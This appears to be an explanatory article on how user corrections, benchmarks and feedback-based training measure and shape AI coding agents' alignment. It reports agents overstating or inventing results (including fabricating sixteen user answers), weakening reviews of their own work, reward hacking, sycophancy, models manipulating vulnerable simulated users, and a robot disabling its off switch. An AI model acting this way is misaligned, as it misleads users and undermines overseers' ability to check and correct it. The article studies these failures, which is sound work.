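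When agents make false claims, they often exaggerate work they really did. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to run in. The test passed, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. Another agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy," but the health check had run on the previous version. A user who asked either agent for evidence would have received a real test result that didn't support the claim.

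Transluce classed an overstatement as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. A model judged each session, and a second model argued against every severe verdict, which should have removed many false alarms. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user later asked where the answers had come from. Agents also seriously weakened the review of their own work in 1.9% of sessions.

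In the lab's own coding sessions, severe overstatement was much rarer, at 0.1% of 3,627. The model, the user and the task could all contribute to the difference. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who complains that agents oversell their work warns that his experience is unusual. He often gives them tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible. If so, benchmarks are a poor place to look for it, because a program can only score tasks that are easy to check.

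### Corrections after nearly half of all prompts

Developers correct agents far more often than agents fail seriously. The later version of *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions recorded up to September 2026. Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, or 50% counting interruptions.

That figure is not a failure rate, because the researchers also count it as a correction when users change their minds, as in "actually, let's do X instead." A small language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human reviewers about whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time.

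Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in terminal sessions, some from an earlier version of the same collection. They counted each failure once, even if the developer complained about it repeatedly, and dropped cases where the evidence was unclear. The definition can evidently change the result about ninefold.

Developers also throw away much of what agents write. About 59% of agents' code ended up in commits. Developers deleted roughly 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote another 8%. The researchers examined 100 deletions, and in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. Some of this waste may be harmless, since a developer can sensibly ask for a rough version, look at it and delete it.

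In 41% of sessions, agents wrote nearly all the committed code, yet they stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This low rate fits with how often they misread requests. One question about the meme website would have settled what the developer wanted. But more questions would mean more interruptions, and some developers had told their agents to stop asking.

### Why a benchmark can't register these failures

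A benchmark like SWE-bench loses information at each step:

1. **It fixes the request in advance.** In the original projects, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, maintainers and contributors often discuss a problem at length. The benchmark turns this into one description and a set of tests, which don't always match. The agent can still misread the description, but no developer will explain what they meant.
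2. **It leaves out the developer.** Nobody has told the agent to keep the change small or to ask before releasing it, so the agent has few personal instructions to break. Nobody objects to what it does, either.
3. **It keeps only the code.** The score ignores the agent's final report and the actions it took along the way.

Two runs that end with identical code get the same benchmark score, even if one agent asked before every risky action and reported its work accurately while the other did neither. Harder tasks or more thorough tests would not change this.

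Suppose two agents each solve 70 of 100 tasks, so both score 70%. The first correctly reports which 30 it failed to solve, while the second reports that it finished all 100. A developer who has learned that the first agent's reports are reliable needs to recheck only those 30 tasks, but has to check all 100 from the second. At 15 minutes per task, checking takes 7.5 hours for the first agent and 25 hours for the second.

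Benchmarks register faulty code, wrong diagnoses and failed commands if they spoil the final result. But at most 32% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found involved any of these three failures, so at least two thirds involved only other kinds. Tests could still catch some of those, such as when an agent misreads a request and builds the wrong feature. The two-thirds figure may also be too high, because developers often fix small coding errors without mentioning them, but they can hardly stop an agent from ignoring a rule without telling it.

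Tests can't score much of the work in real sessions, such as explaining code. In *SWE-chat*, explaining existing code was the most common specific request (18% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12%). Benchmarks also usually treat each task separately, while problems in real projects tend to persist across sessions. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 52% of sessions when the previous session in the same project had it, and in 34% when the previous session didn't. That may be because some projects are harder or have developers who complain more.

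### Failures that tests miss in the code itself

Human reviewers find problems in finished code that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed. Some of these broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

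When maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so "about half" compares AI with people whose work had already been accepted.

The agents in the study used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported a larger gap. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the changes that researchers examined by hand were ready to merge. That study used much larger tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

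### Scoring the report separately

Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its code. An evaluator would pair one piece of finished work with an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one. All three would get the same score for the task, but only the accurate report would get full marks for reporting. The overcautious version matters because an agent could otherwise avoid every false claim by claiming nothing.

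The researchers built a detector that does some of this checking by comparing each claim with the session log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it needs the log, so a benchmark that saves only the final code could not use it. The detector has been tested only on public projects.

Some of the benchmarks that simulate a user also count the corrections that an agent needs.

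### Are these failures becoming more common?

The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. A type of failure can make up a growing share even as it becomes less common. Suppose developers object to 100 failures per 1,000 messages at first and 60 later, and broken constraints grow from 30% to 45% of those failures. The number of broken constraints still falls from 30 to 27 per 1,000 messages.

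Better agents may explain only part of the fall in the overall rate. Developers objected to about 13 failures per 100 messages in editors and 5 in terminals, and the later months contain more terminal sessions. The overall rate would therefore have fallen even if agents had not improved in either setting.

Tang and colleagues examined the shares separately in each setting. The share of broken constraints grew significantly in both. The share of inaccurate self-reports also grew in both, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence for that growth is weaker.

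One explanation is that training rewards what is easy to test, such as working code, more than obedience or honest reporting. Another is that developers' rules files are getting longer, so agents have more rules they can break. The logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also end in April 2026, before the release of today's strongest models, so the current mix of failures may be different.

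### Most sessions still succeed

Most sessions succeed despite frequent corrections. In *SWE-chat*, a language model rated how well each session had gone from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Two people also rated 100 of the sessions, and 88 scored at least 50. Many of the corrections are probably just how developers steer an agent toward what they want.

The success rate may be too high, however, because a session often leaves no public log if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Nobody knows how many sessions are missing for this reason. If they made up 10% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 66. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.

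The logs also come mainly from early adopters who chose to publish them. About 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from the project of the company that makes the logging tool, and 69% used Claude Code. Developers with less experience of agents might notice fewer failures, or encounter more because they give vaguer instructions. Their percentages could be quite different, but a benchmark that scores only the final code would still miss their agents' false reports.

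## Can users' corrections measure how well an assistant is aligned?

Users' corrections are some evidence of whether an assistant does what they want, but the number of corrections is a poor measure of this because it also depends on how many failures users notice and bother to mention. That can change even if the assistant behaves the same way.

The idea behind the count is that if two assistants do the same work for the same users, the one that needs less correction is better aligned with them. The data come from ordinary use and include broken instructions and false reports that a benchmark without a user can't detect. Tang and colleagues suggest running their analysis continuously on live sessions to give feedback to developers and the teams that build agents.

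Even a perfect count of users' corrections would measure only how well the assistant is aligned with the user. A developer who tells an agent to skip the tests may correct the agent for objecting, even though the people who depend on the program would agree with the agent.

### Counting a simulated user's corrections

Real sessions are hard to compare because every developer gives the agent different work. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions so that different agents could attempt the same ones. They kept only sessions with the original code, a clear goal and a result they could check locally. They dropped work that depended on live services or private passwords, where an agent that breaks an instruction can do the most damage.

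A language model plays the developer, because the original developer's messages may not fit what the agent does this time. For example, "you forgot the tests" makes no sense to an agent that wrote them. After each of the agent's turns, the model receives a summary of what the agent did, along with notes on what the original developer wanted and when they stepped in. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent or add a requirement.

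A message counts as a correction if the user says the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. If the user only hints at a problem, the message is a nudge and counts a fifth as much, so two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6. New requests, neutral questions and approvals score zero.

| Model | Tasks solved per attempt | Correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
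| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, which appears to support the idea, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only seven models. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to −0.99, and even that treats the models as independent, although two come from the Claude family and two from GLM. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation is −0.81. Among the four models ranked second to fifth, the two that solved more tasks needed more correction, though the differences are tiny.

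The simulator's design also creates part of the correlation. The simulated user corrects the agent when work is missing or wrong, and the success score depends on whether the agent did what the same original session called for. An agent that leaves half the job undone will therefore tend to get more corrections and a lower success score, although it could use the corrections to finish the job. Some negative correlation would probably appear even if real users behaved quite differently from the simulated one.

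With a correlation this strong, the count may add little to a benchmark that already shows which agents solve more tasks. It would be most useful for distinguishing agents that finish the same work with different amounts of steering, but seven models with two attempts per task are too few to show whether it can.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Four people compared real sessions with simulated ones and tried to pick the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator's messages are evidently believable, but a simulated user can still object to the wrong things or fail to object when it should.

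Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested this more directly. They replayed 89 real sessions with two versions of an agent, telling one to repeat the actions the original developer had objected to and the other to avoid them. If a simulated user reacts as the real one did, the second agent should do better on a score that rewards meeting the user's goals with fewer messages.

With the researchers' own simulator, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With the simulator from *SWE-Together*, it won 55.6%, which could easily be due to chance. In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. It works from the original user's messages, and often none of them fit when the new agent did something different.

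This comparison may be a little unfair to *SWE-Together*, because Kim, Wu and Kim ran all the simulators on the same small model, and for 24 of the sessions they had another model write the prompts that *SWE-Together*'s simulator needed. If the result holds, though, an agent that fails in a new way may get fewer corrections than one that repeats the original agent's mistakes.

Kim, Wu and Kim also used their simulator to rank five newer models. The rank correlation with a ranking based on real users' sessions was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for *SWE-Together*'s ranking. The difference is only one pair of models, because five models make ten pairs and nine were in the same order instead of eight. In a separate study, 16 developers read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

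The amount of feedback also depends heavily on who plays the user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) presents 75 tasks in which a simulated user starts with a vague request and gradually reveals the requirements. The table shows how many exchanges Claude Opus 4.8 had with three versions of that user.

| Simulated user | Average exchanges per task |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 with neutral instructions | 3.60 |
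| Opus 4.7 playing a picky expert | 6.88 |
| GPT-5.5 playing a picky expert | 11.81 |

The agent is the same in every row. These exchanges include new requirements as well as corrections, so their counts aren't comparable with the scores from *SWE-Together*, but they show how much the user alone can change the count.

A model can receive little feedback and still perform poorly. In the same benchmark, Kimi K2.6 had the fewest exchanges of the five models tested, at 2.97 with the Opus 4.7 expert, and also the lowest success rate. In most attempts it submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could ask for the rest. Simulated users can also cause failures. About 12% of the failure labels in *SWE-INTERACT* were for requirements that the user never mentioned.

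There is also no single typical user to simulate. GPT-6 Sol ranked first in Kim, Wu and Kim's comparison on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened along the way, but fourth on tasks where some of the requests did. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four types of simulated user drawn from real interactions, which should at least show how much an agent's results depend on the type of user.

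### Failures that users never mention

Kim, Wu and Kim treat anything the original user didn't object to as accepted. They acknowledge that this overlooks silent dissatisfaction, which other research suggests is very common.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Three language models tagged what happened in each turn, such as a factual error by the assistant or a sign of frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags to classify whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of the failure.

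It found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, in 12% it was visible, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others. Three kinds of invisible failure were especially common:

- **Walkaway:** The conversation ends with the problem unsolved and no complaint.
- **Silent mismatch:** The assistant gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant.
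- **Confidence trap:** The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.

"Invisible" here means invisible in the log. A user who walks away may know perfectly well that the answer was useless.

The 79% probably overstates how often users stay silent when they have a chance to react, because in 63% of all the conversations the user sent only one message. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Visible failures were also most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the result, so a larger share of failures is probably visible in coding logs than in general chat logs.

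The labels are uncertain too. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels for whether and how a conversation had failed when both read the same summaries of tags, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Both models could also be wrong where they agree.

To test whether the pattern was just a product of old models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and replaced the original answers with ones from four newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can learn very little from that, because the users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them.

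### How a worse assistant can get fewer corrections

Correction counts can rank assistants wrongly when one assistant's failures are easier to spot than another's. If users missed the same share of every assistant's failures, the counts would be too low, but the ranking would still be right.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100 tasks | 20 | 15 |
| Share that users notice | Half | Four fifths |
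| Corrections | 10 | 12 |

The count ranks A first, although B fails less often. B could rank lower because it honestly says which parts of its work are unfinished, while A reports that everything is done.

A reviewer who checks the same tasks without seeing the users' messages can help correct the ranking. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 failures by A, 6 of which users had noticed. That suggests that users notice about half of A's failures, so their 10 corrections imply about 20 failures in total. If the reviewer finds 10 failures by B, 8 of which users had noticed, then the 12 corrections imply about 15. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times.

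This works only if the reviewer is no more likely to find the failures that users noticed than the ones users missed. In practice, users and the reviewer will both tend to catch the obvious failures, which makes the estimates too low. The estimates are also very noisy with numbers this small. Even a reviewer who never missed a failure would have to check about 900 tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 20% and 15%.

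### Why similar logs give 5 or 46

Researchers can also get very different rates from many of the same sessions. *SWE-chat* reports 46 pushbacks per 100 prompts, while Tang and colleagues found 5 misalignments per 100 terminal messages. About 69% of their terminal sessions come from the first release of *SWE-chat*, which reported pushback in 41% of turns, so differences between agents and developers can't explain most of the gap.

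The two methods can produce different counts from the same session. Suppose a developer sends an agent ten messages. In three, the developer complains about the same broken button. In another, they ask for a different layout after seeing the first, and in a fifth they report an error that the agent may not have caused. The other five messages move the work forward. *SWE-chat* would probably count five messages as pushback, or 50 per 100. Tang and colleagues would probably count only the broken button as a misalignment, or 10 per 100.

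*SWE-chat* instructs its classifier to lean toward labeling a doubtful message as pushback if the message contains words like "wrong" or "you missed." Tang and colleagues instead drop doubtful cases, but they don't seem to miss many failures that way. Two people who checked 30 sessions rated the completeness of the results at 1.77 out of 2 on average.

Both methods are reasonable because they have different purposes. *SWE-chat* measures how often developers have to steer the agent, while Tang and colleagues measure how many separate things go wrong. One agent's score under the first method therefore shouldn't be compared with another's under the second.

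### When the count changes for other reasons

Even with a fixed method, the count can stay the same or rise while agents get better, because users give better agents harder work.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 10% | 5% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 40% | 20% |
| Tasks it receives | 80 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 80 hard |
| Total failures | 16 | 17 |

In this example, the new agent fails half as often on both kinds of task, yet users see slightly more failures. Something similar may have happened in *SWE-chat*, where pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026 even though models improved a lot. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

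Comparing agents on similar tasks would help. In *SWE-chat*, the pushback rate reached 74% for work on user interfaces, so an agent that gets more of this work will look worse for that reason alone. But tasks on the same topic can still differ in difficulty, and a developer may describe a hard task and an easy one in much the same words.

Users who change their minds also inflate the pushback count in *SWE-chat*, though *SWE-Together* tries to exclude such cases. Users changed their overall goal in only about 5% of the *SWE-chat* sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, and in 8% of the others, so changes of goal probably explain little of the pushback. But users can change many small details without changing the goal.

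The most misleading change in users' habits is that they stop complaining. A developer who has corrected an agent ten times for the same mistake may start fixing it by hand. The number of corrections then falls, just as it would if the agent had improved. Tang and colleagues expect this change to hide small coding errors more than broken rules.

The share of an agent's code that developers keep is ambiguous in the same way. In *SWE-chat*, 65% of agents' code ended up in commits in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. The code may have been better in the first group of sessions, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

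### Which adaptations could serve as signals?

Other habits could show what has happened to users who no longer complain. Software could record several of these habits with the user's permission, but each can also have causes other than disappointment.

| Adaptation | What software could record | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added rule | A new line in the rules file soon after a correction | The project has a new part |
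| Extra check | Rerunning tests after the agent reports that they passed | The work is unusually important |
| Withdrawn task | Handwritten changes to code the agent used to edit | The developer wants practice |
| Tighter limit | A return from automatic to manual approval | The project now has sensitive data |
| Second attempt | The same request to another model | The developer wants more ideas |

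Few of the rule changes that Cai and colleagues examined corrected an AI error, so a raw count of added rules would mostly measure how projects grow. A new rule is better evidence of an AI error when it comes soon after a user's correction about the same thing.

Interruptions also need careful interpretation. In *SWE-chat*, the step in which an agent finishes its plan and asks to begin made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many of those users were probably reading the plan and redirecting the agent before it changed any code, which is good supervision and may prevent several corrections later.

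Tasks that users stop giving the assistant are probably the most valuable signal, because they can reveal users whom a count of corrections misses. They are also the hardest to record, because the software would need to track who now does the work. Employers could misuse such records to monitor their staff, which is a good reason to collect them only from volunteers.

These signals are more informative together. If corrections fall while users check less and delegate more, the agent has probably improved, although the users may just have become careless. If corrections fall while users check more and take tasks back, they have more likely given up correcting it. A company that tracked only corrections would see the same drop in both cases.

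To test these signals, researchers need cases where they know from another source that an agent became worse. Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, is a good candidate because it affected only some users. If those users then added more rules, checked the agent's work more or took back more tasks than the others, the signals would be responding to a real fault. Anthropic would have to compare equally active users, since people who send more messages are more likely to have one misrouted and have more occasions to add a rule.

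A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one of two versions of an agent and have independent reviewers check a sample of each version's work, including sessions in which users didn't complain. If users' corrections are a useful signal, ranking the two versions by them should give the same order as the reviewers' ranking.

The test should also include a third version of the agent that fails as often as the worse of the two but always reports that its work is finished. This version would have to work on disposable copies of projects, with volunteers who know that an agent may mislead them. If it scores better than the honest version with the same failure rate, the signal rewards agents for hiding their failures.

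## What happens when assistants are trained on user behavior?

Training on user behavior can make an assistant better at following instructions, but it can also teach it to flatter users or hide its mistakes. When a company rewards an assistant for receiving fewer corrections from users, training favors any change that lowers the number, whether the assistant makes fewer mistakes or hides them better. Using corrections only to compare two finished versions of an assistant doesn't change either one.

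### Why corrections are worth learning from

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models correction as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is, so if the person switches it off, that is evidence that the action would have been bad. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games.

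Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The deletion has an 80% chance of saving the user 10 minutes and a 20% chance of losing them 20. Deleting the folder without asking saves 4 minutes on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). Asking a user who always judges correctly saves 8 minutes on average, because the user stops only the bad deletions. If the user judges wrongly a quarter of the time, asking saves 5 minutes. If they are wrong more than a third of the time, deleting without asking saves more time.

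A person's corrections become less valuable as their errors grow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The machine's uncertainty also matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is fallible, a robot that is certain about what they want will disable its off switch.

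In these games, the robot's goal is to benefit the person, and a correction is only evidence about what would benefit them. An assistant trained to avoid corrections has a different goal, and would be rewarded even for describing an important folder as junk, as long as the user believed it.

### Learning from follow-up messages

One way to avoid rewarding silence is to learn from what users write. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this in three steps:

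1. The model answers a request, and the user sends another message.
2. The software adds that message to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would now be to write each word of its first answer.
3. Training makes the words that became less likely rarer in future answers, and the words that became more likely more common.

In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no" on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. When the model is given the complaint, it assigns a lower probability to the extra words. If the probability of one of those words falls from 40% to 10%, the training signal for that word is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

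The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
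| Math and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, but they came without anyone labeling the answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general answers and lost 1.2 on math and coding. The method also adapted to individual simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time.

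None of these tests checks whether a model reports its own work honestly. If a user believes a model's false claim that it finished a task and replies "great, thanks," this method would probably make such claims more common. If the user leaves without replying, the model learns nothing from the failure.

### Learning from edits

A user who edits an assistant's draft shows what they wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from these edits. The model can be trained to imitate the edited version, to prefer it to the original draft, or to minimize the size of the edit.

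Users often fix only part of a draft, so a model trained to imitate the edited version also copies the remaining faults. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of how serious the error was, since deleting the word "not" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. Misra and colleagues therefore train several models in different ways and use whichever leads to the fewest edits. This approach did best overall in tests with simulated users.

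A draft that the user leaves alone has a cost of zero, even if they missed a serious mistake in it.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor trains its coding models on how people react to them. One of these, Tab, suggests the next change while a developer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model should show nothing below that.

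The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, its agent model for larger jobs, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious declines in performance and releases it. In a comparative test with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

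Composer also learned two shortcuts. One was to make invalid requests to tools, such as a file reader, when it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid requests, so the model avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

The second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The model made fewer and fewer edits, though the extra questions might have looked like progress because agents usually ask too few. Cursor changed the reward once its monitoring showed the decline in edits.

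Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who need working code will notice. This is plausible for broken requests and missing edits, but less convincing for errors that users don't notice, because the faulty code stays in the project and counts as a success.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after beginning its release. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly flattering or agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

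The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with changes involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the release, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to randomly chosen users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

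The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company was partly checking the model with the same signal it had used in training.

Some users notice flattery and change their habits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found people who had stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. As such users stop conversing, a growing share of the ratings comes from people who like the flattery.

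### More hearts and more goodbyes

An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of user ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used as their signal the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and tested all three on real users.

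| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model trained on hearts learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye in reply after reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

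Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The version with that increase also produced roughly 20,800 more replies per million containing "bye." A company that looked only at hearts would have judged that version a clear success.

### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Before these product reports, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested a worse case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on approval from simulated users, some of whom would approve of harmful answers. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report falsely that the booking had succeeded.

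In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

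Later work suggests the harm can also spread to everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to be told they had done nothing wrong. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault.

The original model judged 34% of the people whom the community had blamed to be not at fault. This share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and stayed about the same when there were none. After training with validation-seekers, the model was still about as good at distinguishing people who were at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often.

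Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share rose by 11 points among at-fault people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who didn't ask. So adding "be honest with me" to the instructions may not undo what the model learned from other people.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly targeted the users who sought validation, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Whether training harms a few users or all of them may therefore depend on how well the model can tell them apart. But Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users, and their main results come from one small model.

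### Two ways to get fewer corrections

Users can make fewer corrections because an assistant makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to notice. In this example, the reward is the same in both cases.

| Per 100 tasks | Before training | Better work | Harder-to-notice errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Share that users notice | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Corrections | 10 | 6 | 6 |
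| Failures that users miss | 10 | 6 | 14 |

Training tends to produce whichever change is easier. On a task the model can't yet do, writing a convincing report may be much easier than solving the problem.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after it was trained on human preferences. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The judges had only 3 to 10 minutes per answer and might have caught more errors with more time, but many users are also in a hurry.

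### Independent checks on a sample

One remedy is to have independent reviewers check a random sample of the assistant's work, including tasks where the user didn't complain. The company can then penalize errors that users missed.

The penalty for hiding errors would have to be large to discourage it. Suppose the assistant gains one point by hiding an error and avoiding a correction, and reviewers check 5% of its tasks. If they catch every hidden error in those tasks, the penalty must be more than 20 points for hiding errors to lower the assistant's average score. If they catch only half, it must be more than 40.

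Evidence for using independent judgment as a remedy is indirect. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that its user data had missed, which supports the approach. But a small sample of conversations can miss behavior aimed at a few people. If an assistant manipulates only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users.

Training can also produce harmful behavior that reviewers miss. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in standard safety training helped even less. It improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful advice.

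### Waiting for the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for feedback after users have seen the consequences. A user may like an answer today and find next week that it was wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The best evidence for this comes from *RLHS* (2025), in which evaluators saw simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before judging it. Models trained on this feedback were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate reactions, and users were still highly satisfied. However, *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated decisions.

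Training an assistant on a short-term signal in place of a long-term one is risky, even when the first predicts the second. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week, yet training on hearts made the model less helpful. Continued use is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since people keep using assistants they distrust.

Waiting also slows down training. Cursor can update Composer every five hours because it learns from immediate reactions, but it may take months to find out that code is hard to maintain.

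### Keeping some signals out of training

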